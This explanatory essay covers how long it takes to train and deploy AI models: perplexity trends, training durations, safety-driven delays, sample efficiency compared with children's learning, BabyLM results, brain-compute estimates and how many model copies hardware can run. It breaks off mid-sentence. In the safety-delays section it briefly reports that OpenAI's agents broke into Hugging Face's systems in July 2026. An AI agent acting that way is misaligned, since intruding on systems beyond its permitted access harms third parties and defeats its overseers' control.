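OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) helps to separate the two. It reports how well the company's base models, the models that pretraining produces, predict the next token in computer code that they did not see in training. The score, called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A more recent model scored about 0.76, or 47%.

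The gain from 40% to 47% may be more important than it looks. OpenAI reports that its model began to solve important open problems in mathematics when the company upgraded to the base model that scored 0.76. The upgrade may not have caused this, because OpenAI was also improving its post-training over the same period.

The scores improved unevenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being released almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came mostly from post-training, especially from teaching models to reason at length before answering. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and were much better by GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the rapid gains of 2026 mostly to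 long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the work.

The improved scores are good evidence that at least some of OpenAI's 2026 releases involved new pretraining, but they don't show whether OpenAI trained a new model from scratch or continued pretraining an older one. An unchanged score doesn't prove that a company reused its old base model either, because the company may have pretrained a new one that was cheaper to run. GPT-5, for instance, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer.

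There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of code, and it changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect the comparison with later models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts that it is. Microsoft has since published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and Google had not published equivalent scores when thezvi called on them to, so outsiders could not use such scores to tell which of their releases involved new pretraining.

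Very large increases in scale are much rarer than new releases. OpenAI used about 68 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, and the two came out 34 months apart. By You's calculation, a company would have to expand its computing capacity tenfold every year to release a model a hundred times larger every two years. He considers this unrealistic. He thinks every three years might be feasible, although capacity would still have to grow about fivefold a year. Transformer suggests that OpenAI could have waited another year for a larger GPT-5, but was under intense pressure to release something better sooner.

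The two-month gap between releases is therefore shorter than the time needed to redesign a machine. For a model with new pretraining, the four to seven months from the start of the run to release is a better estimate. A model that also needs far more hardware may take years, because the company has to build the data centres first.

### Small models

Small models can take much less time. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo took 6.9 days to train a version of GPT-2 Medium, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Training Grok 3 took about 390,000 times as much compute but only 13 times as long, because xAI used many more chips.

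The GPT-2 Medium run needed 8.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 26 days, and eight would take a little over three. Ten thousand would in theory finish in less than four minutes, but dividing such a small job among so many chips would lose most of the benefit. Better methods also reduce the time. If algorithmic efficiency for this model tripled every year, researchers in 2026 would need about one eighty-first of the compute and could get the same result in about two hours on the original chips. That rate is an estimate of general progress, so the true saving for a small model could be quite different.

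Systems for narrow tasks can be trained even faster. Epoch AI lists a training time of 0.03 days, or about 43 minutes, for Swift, a drone-racing system from 2023. But training can take a long time even when it uses little compute. Epoch lists 272 days for Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, which learned to play games, although it used only about a quarter as much compute as the GPT-2 Medium run. A team with few chips, or with a program that is hard to split across chips, may need months to train a small model.

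Short runs are useful mainly for research. In the 90 days of a frontier run, a team that needs two hours per experiment could do more than a thousand experiments one after another on a single group of chips, and far more if it had several groups. The team can learn from each result before planning the next test, whereas a company can test a method at full size only a few times a year. The time it takes to train a small model therefore affects how quickly methods improve, but it can't be used to estimate how soon a frontier model will be ready.

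### Delays for safety and security

Developers sometimes deliberately slow the process. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic announced a longer planned delay on 30 November 2026. It had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the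 delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot fully check the delay, because they never saw the original date and will not see when pretraining starts. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. A false statement in that document would carry legal risks, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something.

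Starting the run six weeks late may delay the finished model by only about a month. If Anthropic's researchers keep making their methods three times as efficient each year, they will be able to do about 13% more with the same chips after those six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days could then reach the same result in about 79.

The effect on AI progress as a whole could be smaller still. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median delay of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that this is the delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities rather than to Anthropic's next model, and that the company has continued its other research in the meantime. He thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most of the six weeks would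 not delay later progress.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day delay after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The AI Futures Project expects this shorter delay to have a larger effect if Anthropic maintains it as AI takes over more of the research, postponing the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

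Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such rules would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule can apply to each new model. Research can continue during a wait because a company can still use the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly less capable. These estimates all come from one forecasting model and depend heavily on how much of the research AI will do.

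## What a model learns from, compared with a childhood

A frontier model needs far more examples than a child does to learn a skill, so researchers say it has much lower sample efficiency. Developers can still pretrain one in about three months because they process many examples at once across many chips.

### Many examples at once

During training, thousands of chips process different passages using the same weights. Each group of chips calculates how the weights should change to reduce its prediction errors. The training program averages these changes, adjusts the weights once and sends the new weights to every group. Engineers call the text used for one adjustment a batch.

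*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) gives the training settings for a small language model with about 120 million weights. Training went through a collection of 100 million words ten times and adjusted the weights 12,330 times, once for each batch of 131,072 tokens, or about 81,000 words. A child who hears ten million words a year takes about three days to hear that many.

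Parallel training has limits because each adjustment starts from the weights the last one produced, so the adjustments have to happen in order. A developer with more chips can put more text into each batch, but beyond some size the adjustment averaged over the batch hardly changes, and the extra chips add little. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that with a fixed amount of text, larger batches can also mean fewer adjustments.

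### The words in a childhood

Children hear at most about ten million words a year, according to *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023). *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) cites recordings from one child's home that suggest at least five to ten million. By those figures, a 13-year-old has heard between 65 and 130 million words, and 100 million is a reasonable middle value. Children in homes with little talk may hear only about a million words a year, and they also learn to speak and reason.

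Most leading developers don't publish how much text they use, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B allows an estimate. It has 405 billion weights, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Its 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore correspond to

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

or about 12 trillion words. That is as many words as 120,000 children hear by the age of 13. Since the training run lasted 89 days, the chips got through about one childhood's worth of words every minute.

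More recent models have probably trained on more text. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a 2026 estimate of 10¹⁴ bytes for all the text on the internet, which it treats as the largest language model's training data. At six bytes per English word, including the space, that would be about 17 trillion words, or as many as in 170,000 childhoods.

These ratios exaggerate how inefficiently models learn, because a model learns much more from its text than a 13-year-old knows. It learns many languages, programming, and large parts of law and medicine. An educated adult would be a fairer comparison. An avid reader might read 400 million words by age 20, which lowers Llama's ratio to about 30,000.

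Models still learn from far more text than people do. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* notes that GPT-4 did better than roughly 88% of test takers on the American law school entrance exam. Those test takers had prepared with a tiny fraction of the text GPT-4 was trained on, yet roughly 12% of them did as well or better.

### Counting what a child sees

In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that counting words misses most of what a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. A language model at the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this measure, the child had received more than 50 times as much data as the model, although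 a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's text.

In the 2026 version of the comparison, reported by The Next Web, the child and the largest model each take in about 10¹⁴ bytes. The figure for text is five times higher than before, and the figure for the child is ten times lower. The child's new figure implies that vision supplies about 1.7 megabytes a second, close to the estimate of 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes) cited in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*. The ratio of the child's input to the model's fell from 50 to about one between the two versions, so the comparison is too rough to show which learner is more efficient, but it does show that a child's total input isn't small.

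Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Fridman objected in the interview that language is already heavily compressed. The sentence "the bridge is closed" takes 20 bytes, while one second of looking at the bridge counts as more than a million, nearly all of which repeat the previous second. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it is full of information about how objects behave, which people rarely write down.

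Blind children are a problem for the argument, at least for language. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) points out that they learn to speak largely without issue, although research has linked vision to faster language learning. If hearing carries 10⁵ bits a second, 16,000 hours of hearing provide about 7 × 10¹¹ bytes, less than 1% of the text used to train a large model. Touch adds more data, but a blind child still appears to learn a language from far less raw data than a model uses.

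The gap may be small or absent for vision. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) compared newborn chicks with vision transformers, a common type of neural network for images, in matched surroundings. The networks learned an object's high-level features even when it was the only object they saw, and the study concluded that they did not need more data than the chicks. The study did not match the number of images, because there is no agreed way to count the images an animal sees. If the brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second, a chick that sleeps half the time sees about 430,000 on its first day. At the same rate, LeCun's four-year-old has seen more than 500 million.

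Which images a learner gets also matters. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) used video from cameras worn on children's heads to train networks that link words to what is in view when someone says them. Networks trained on unfiltered video needed more data to match one trained on a filtered selection. A child may do some of this filtering by choosing what to look at, pick up and ask about, which a count of bytes doesn't measure.

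LeCun concluded in 2024 that text carries too little information for a model to learn how the world works. Since then, OpenAI's models, trained largely on text, have solved important open problems in mathematics, so models can learn much more reasoning from text than he expected. His argument is stronger for physical skills. In 2026 he was still pointing to the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

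### Thirty years of a brain's computing

Data is one input to learning and computing is another. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does:

- adding up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail
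- scaling up from a part of the brain, such as the retina, that existing programs can imitate
- using the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit
- inferring computation from how much information moves around the brain

He gave most weight to the first, which suggested that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough. For example, if a brain has 10¹⁴ connections, each connection passes on one signal a second, and imitating each signal takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

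Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second a brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| FLOP per second for a brain | Total over 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with that total |
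|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | one two-thousandth as much |

Training Grok 4 took more computing than a person's first three decades, across the whole range that Carlsmith found most plausible. At the central estimate, developers passed that level in 2022, when Google trained PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be *enough* to match the brain with the right software, which perhaps nobody knows how to write. Carlsmith did not try to count the brain's actual operations or estimate how much computing it takes to learn what a brain knows.

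Children may need fewer words than language models partly because their brains do more computation on each one. If so, developers are using plentiful text so that they can use less computation in training. At Carlsmith's central figure, a brain does about 4 × 10²³ FLOP over 13 years, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for every word the child hears. Llama 3.1 405B's training used about 3 × 10¹² per word, over a thousand times less. Much of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language, so the true difference is smaller.

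### Training on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Its main English track allows 100 million words, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes as close to what a child hears by age 13. A smaller track allows ten million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants may use their own text, but a model may go through it only about ten times, because the organisers consider hundreds of repetitions unlike anything in a childhood.

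Only about 28 million of the 100 million words in the standard collection come from speech to and around children. Most of the rest come from film subtitles, children's stories, adult conversation and an encyclopedia in simple English.

Models learn grammar surprisingly well from this. One test presents pairs of sentences that differ in a small way, such as whether the verb agrees with the subject, and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Charpentier and colleagues report that in 2025 some entries did about as well on it as a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. This weakens the argument that children must be born knowing much of their grammar because they hear too little to learn it. It doesn't refute the argument, because the models went through their text several times and much of it was carefully edited.

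Other abilities lag behind. The 2025 entries scored below humans on a set of language understanding tasks and couldn't reliably pick up a new task from a few examples, as larger models can and as a child does when learning a board game. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism for learning from a few examples develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or about 19 to 38 childhoods' worth of words.

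Results improved slightly in 2026. On 8 September, the highest public score in the ten-million-word track was 42.25, from a model developed by Qiushi Engine, an AI system from Zhejiang University that designs and runs its own experiments. Qiushi Engine's previous model scored 42.02, and the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. Yang and colleagues describe how Qiushi Engine rewrote some training text more compactly, then hid more of the nearby clues so that the model had to use information from further back.

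That score averages nine measures, two of which assess how closely a model's behaviour matches that of human readers and learners, so it isn't a percentage of English mastered. On the separate measures, ten leading entries scored between 67 and 73 for choosing the grammatical sentence and between 17 and 29 for keeping track of objects as they move from box to box. They scored between 36 and 41 on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5.

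The gain was larger in a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. Edman and Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026) led the track when they submitted it, scoring 52.4 against 45.9 for the organisers' reference model. They used an existing language model to shorten the English text and translate it into the other two languages. That model had learned from far more text than the rules allow an entrant, so Qwenfant benefited indirectly from text that isn't included in its word count.

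This help accounted for less of the improvement than one might expect. On the public tests, joining short fragments into longer passages raised the average score from 39.5 to 45.8, and shortening and translating the text raised it to 48.5. A network four times larger added less than one point, and only with a gentler method of training on the final tasks. Without that method, the larger network did much worse.

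BabyLM models are much less skilled than a child and use far less computing. Training the 120-million-weight model took about 10¹⁸ FLOP, several hundred thousand times less than a brain uses in 13 years by Carlsmith's central estimate. Choshen and colleagues chose not to limit computing, partly because entrants are unlikely to exceed what a child has. The competition therefore doesn't rule out matching a child with 100 million words and far more computing. The small gain from Qwenfant's larger network suggests that this would also need better methods.

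Adding images has not helped so far either. None of the 2025 entries that trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' reference models. If LeCun is right, vision should be useful, but captioned photographs are a poor substitute for the continuous visual input a child gets while moving around and handling things.

### Years of practice in months

A developer does not need existing data if a computer can generate the experience. Many copies of a program can practise in a simulation at the same time, often faster than real time, and the developer can train one set of weights on their combined experience.

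AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go by playing itself 4.9 million times. Carlsmith uses this figure to show how much repetition training takes. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, so the program needed about 45 times as many to become stronger than any human player.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after practising for about 45,000 years of game time in ten months, which is about 54,000 times faster than real time. A professional's 20,000 hours of practice add up to a little over two years of nonstop play, so OpenAI Five needed almost 20,000 times as much play to win. The champions could also handle many game characters that the match left out.

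Robotics now uses the same approach. In March 2025, Nvidia said it had generated 780,000 simulated robot movements in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. That is about 590 times faster than people could have demonstrated them. Adding the simulated movements to real recordings improved the performance of Nvidia's humanoid robot model, GR00T N1, by 40%. But the simulation started from a small set of human demonstrations, and its output worked best as a supplement to real ones.

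Practice in simulation requires an accurate simulator and a way to score the result. The rules of Go provide both exactly. But a simulated robot hand may slip less than a real one, and nobody has a reliable simulator of a company's customers. Some results, such as how a farmer's new crop will do, can only be learned by waiting, and a machine learner has to wait for them just as a person does.

### Learning done by evolution

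A child may also need less data because some of its abilities are inherited and don't have to be learned. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Young mice of one species, raised by foster mothers of another, still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

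In Zador's account, evolution adjusts the genome over generations, and learning adjusts the brain within each lifetime. Training a network has to do both jobs, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". On this view, comparing a model's 12 trillion words with a child's 100 million covers all of the model's learning but only the last stage of the human's.

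However, the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. Its roughly three billion chemical letters can hold at most about one gigabyte. Zador compares this with the information needed to list a brain's wiring. Identifying one of 10¹¹ nerve cells takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times more than the genome can store. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as a wiring pattern that repeats across the cortex, instead of a complete plan. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it may be an advantage because general rules are more likely to work in new situations. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to artificial networks by treating innate ability as lossy compression, which keeps the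 important patterns and discards detail.

The bottleneck also weakens the claim that evolution explains the whole difference in data. The genome's gigabyte is about a hundred-thousandth of the 10¹⁴ bytes used to train a large model, and it has to specify the rest of the body too. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning and a readiness to notice faces or speech, but not vocabulary or case law. Zador himself calls humans an outlier in how long they spend learning, and his best examples are skills that animals have at birth or soon after. Reading is only a few thousand years old, so a child's ability to learn it quickly must depend on abilities that evolved for other purposes.

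Zador wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's command of language and reasoning, and that larger versions of existing methods seemed unlikely to reach even a mouse's intelligence. Language models have since surpassed four-year-olds on most tests of language and reasoning. But they learned from far more data than a child does, which fits his explanation of why animals learn so quickly.

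Researchers can try to give a network a similar head start. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), a BabyLM entry, trains a model on structural data first, then on English, Dutch and Chinese. Ordinary developers can do this more simply by starting with an existing model's weights. Stored at two bytes each, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B fill about 810 gigabytes, so a new model can start with hundreds of times more information than a parent's genome can carry.

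### Learning done by other people

A language model learns from text written by adults. Someone who wrote a thousand words a day for 40 years would produce about 15 million, so 12 trillion words equal the output of about 800,000 such writers. These people drew on their childhoods and education, and on what they learned by farming, treating patients or running experiments. In three months of pretraining, the model learns from the written results without repeating any of the work that led to them.

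Training a model depends on human development, because the model learns from text that people took centuries to produce. Children also rely on earlier generations, since they learn arithmetic and history from adults and don't have to rediscover them. But each child has to learn the culture again, whereas a developer can reuse the same stored text for every new model without waiting for people to produce it again.

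The slow pace of human learning also limits a model when it needs knowledge that nobody has written down. If surgeons are still working out a new operation, there may be only a few reports to train on, and more chips won't produce the missing ones. A human trainee has an advantage here because they can watch and ask questions. The supply of human writing also grows only as fast as people write, which could hold back AI systems that need new data to build better successors.

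A machine can sometimes learn a skill without drawing on what people already know about it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules and the results of its own games, without any records of human play. Models can learn in a similar way in mathematics and programming, because software can check a proof or run a program and reward correct work that no person has done before. In medicine or management, results may take years to appear and depend on how people respond, so a model has to rely on what people have already learned or collect new experience only as fast as events happen.

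## Copying a trained model and running many copies

An operator makes a working copy of a trained model by sending its stored weights to a machine, loading them into the memory of the machine's chips and starting the software that generates tokens. The copy takes anywhere from under a second to several minutes to start working, depending on how much of this the operator has done in advance.

### From stored file to first token

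A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of 1,000 gigabytes. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, measured a peak of 400 gigabits a second, or 50 gigabytes, on the network links that join AI chips in a data centre. At that speed, the transfer takes

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 50 gigabytes per second = 20 seconds

A model of this size runs on many chips, each with its own link, so the operator can send different parts of the file at once. With eight links, the transfer would in theory take 2.5 seconds.

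Developers have timed real transfers carefully because post-training requires so many. Some chips run the model on practice problems while others adjust the weights, and the new weights must then replace the old ones on every chip running the model. Several groups have published times for Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot's program, *checkpoint engine*, updates it across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes how engineers cut an update from 53 seconds to 7.2 by sending weights directly from machine to machine instead of broadcasting them. Licker and colleagues moved the weights from 256 training chips to 128 others in about 1.3 seconds by having every training chip send its own share.

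There is little left to gain from faster transfers within a data centre. In *WeightBridge*, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) moved Kimi K2 at two bytes per weight in about twice the shortest time that the network allowed. Saving seconds was useful because chips in one production system were spending up to 27% of their time waiting for new weights. The network may not be the main delay. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), 260 gigabytes of weights reach each machine in about 0.7 seconds, but gathering, converting and loading them takes longer. Between data centres, a full update of about 500 gigabytes takes minutes to hours, depending on the set-up, according to a speaker at a 2026 conference held by AI Engineer.

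All these machines were already running the model's software. A machine that has to load the model and prepare the software from scratch goes through what engineers call a cold start. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured cold starts of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than ten billion weights, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. Once ready, a model took 0.08 to 0.81 seconds to produce its first token in response to a request of typical length.

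*Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that the time needed to load weights grows in direct proportion to model size. But the largest models in Yuan and colleagues' test had at least 40 times as many weights as the smallest and took only six times as long to start, because part of the work is about the same for any model. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) timed the stages of startup for a model with seven billion weights. Loading the weights took 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds, and most of the rest was spent compiling code, starting programs and working out how much memory was available.

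Starting a copy of a model can take much longer when its weights must be loaded from slow storage. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model with eight billion weights started in about 11 seconds when the weights were already in the machine's main memory, but took 138 to 201 seconds when the machine had to fetch them from storage. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes a way to avoid storage, in which a new server copies the weights directly from the chips of a running server. This cut the loading time for DeepSeek-R1, a large model, from several minutes to a few seconds.

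### Many copies on one set of weights

Most new copies don't need a cold start, because they can share weights that are already in a chip's memory. To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's weights, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model running on 20 chips. Reading the weights takes about 27 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.05, so if the chips served only one conversation, their arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

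Operators avoid this waste by reading the weights once and using them to calculate the next token in many conversations. In the same example, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading only if there were about 540 conversations. Each conversation counts as a separate copy, although they all use the same weights.

A copy also needs memory for its context, the text it has read and written so far. The chips store intermediate results for every token of context so they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the requirements for Kimi K2.6, a later Moonshot model with a trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, while a context of 8,500 tokens takes up less than 0.3 gigabytes. Adding a second copy using the same weights therefore takes less than a thousandth of the memory the first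 one needed.

Epoch AI's estimate of a few dozen chips per running copy is therefore an estimate per loaded set of weights. If each set serves several hundred copies, a developer with 30,000 chips can run several hundred thousand copies rather than a thousand.

### How many copies the hardware can run

As a first approximation,

number of copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

where both kinds of compute are in FLOP per second. The compute per copy is the number of tokens it generates each second multiplied by the FLOP needed for each token. That is about two FLOP for every weight the model uses. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token. For example, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, put the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion at a time.

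A developer can use its training chips to run copies once training ends. If a run as large as Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips average

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Suppose that the finished model uses 100 billion weights per token. Each token then takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and a copy that generates 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ FLOP per second. The hardware could run about 5.8 million copies. (If each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, it could run only 58,000.)

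The figure of almost six million is much too high for agents working on long tasks, because the formula counts only the arithmetic on the weights. The chips can read the weights once for many copies, but they have to read each copy's context separately for every token. The contexts also have to fit into memory alongside the weights. An agent working on a large computer program can easily build up 100,000 tokens of context, which takes about 12 times as much memory as the 8,500 tokens in Epoch AI's example.

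Epoch AI estimated how longer contexts would affect the output of the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. If copies read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they wrote, these chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. If copies read 128,000 tokens instead, the chips could generate 500 million a second, or 40 times less. A reduction of that size would turn 5.8 million copies into about 145,000. Even at the lower rate, all the Blackwell chips together could run about 14 million copies at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI considered acceptable. By comparison, there are about 30 million software engineers in the world.

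Tests on real hardware also show that memory matters. Quilici and colleagues recorded coding agents at work and replayed the sessions on servers with eight chips. The median request contained 88,000 tokens. They ran 384 sessions at once on a server with room for about 43 million tokens of context, and 196 on one with room for 22 million, or about 112,000 tokens per session in both cases.

That is 48 sessions per chip on the larger server. By Epoch AI's figures, a similar chip can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at its peak, which would be enough to run 3,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens a second each. The comparison is rough, because chips don't reach their peak in practice and agents spend some time waiting. But Epoch AI found that chips achieve about 65% of their peak in the parts of the work limited by arithmetic, so inefficient arithmetic explains little of the gap.

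Newer chips have eased the memory limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), notes that Epoch AI calculated the capacity to run agents from the chips' specifications. In a test with one large model, the actual output of Nvidia's GB300 chip was about half the calculated figure. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the GB300's successor will improve on the GB300 only about 2.2-fold, whereas the GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the older H200.

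### Increasing returns from training once

By Epoch AI's formula for output, I × Tᶜ, a developer that doubles its compute more than doubles its output. The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that doubling I, the compute spent on running copies, doubles the output of a given model. The second is that a developer can make up for less training by spending more on running the model. If it divides T, the training compute, by x, it can keep output the same by multiplying I by xᶜ:

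f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·xᶜ)

Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I·Tᶜ). Since output is proportional to running compute, this equals a constant times I·Tᶜ.

Developers balance the computing used to train a model against the computing used to run it. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on a larger model's answers, so that each use takes less computing. They can also do less training and have the model reason at greater length, or have it answer several times and keep the best attempt.

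Epoch AI argues that AI has a source of increasing returns that human workers lack, because a developer that spends twice as much on training a model improves every copy it runs. Extra spending on one employee's education improves only that employee. Human economies can also have increasing returns, since more people and money lead to more research, and everyone can use the results.

To show how powerful the effect could be, Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI systems manufacture the chips they run on. Half of the chips, K, train the model, and the other half run copies that make more chips. If c is 1, the equations are

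dK/dt = ½·K·T

dT/dt = ½·K

If K = T = 1 at the start, the number of chips doubles after 1.05 units of time, again after another 0.65, and again after another 0.43. K becomes infinite after 3.14 units, much like the research community in Solomonoff's equations.

Epoch AI calls this a toy model with many unrealistic assumptions, such as that chips never wear out and that output always rises in proportion to the number of AI workers. The returns must also run out eventually, because even a perfectly trained model needs at least about one operation to generate a token. By combining methods, developers can typically trade training compute against running compute over a range of only a few factors of ten.

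Running twice as many copies of today's models gets twice as much work done only if there are enough separate tasks for them. Ten thousand copies can review ten thousand contracts at once, but for a single contract or difficult proof, the speed of each copy and the way the copies divide the work matter more.

### How fast one copy works

People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute and read silently at roughly 240. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) tests how many agents different hardware can serve at three speeds, the fastest being 180 tokens a second, chosen to match the services companies sell for DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens a second per user for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, on specially optimised software.

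| Activity | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speaking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | 3.3 | 150 | 1 |
| Person reading | 5.3 | 240 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, slow service | 20 | 900 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, medium service | 60 | 2,700 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, fast service | 180 | 8,100 | 54 |
| GLM-5, optimised software | 500 | 22,500 | 150 |

Models read even faster than they write, because the chips can process all the tokens in a request at once. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a model read a request of about 750 words and began its reply in less than a second. A person would take about three minutes just to read it.

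A copy that writes 18 times as fast as a person speaks doesn't necessarily finish a job in one-eighteenth of the time. It may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer, while people can think without putting every step into words. A copy working as an agent also has to wait for programs to run and websites to respond, and faster chips for the model don't shorten those waits.

Operators can have faster copies or more of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, treats this as a trade-off between the cost of each token and the speed at which a model can generate one continuous text. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 shows how it works on a rack of 72 chips. If B copies each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, the time in milliseconds is about

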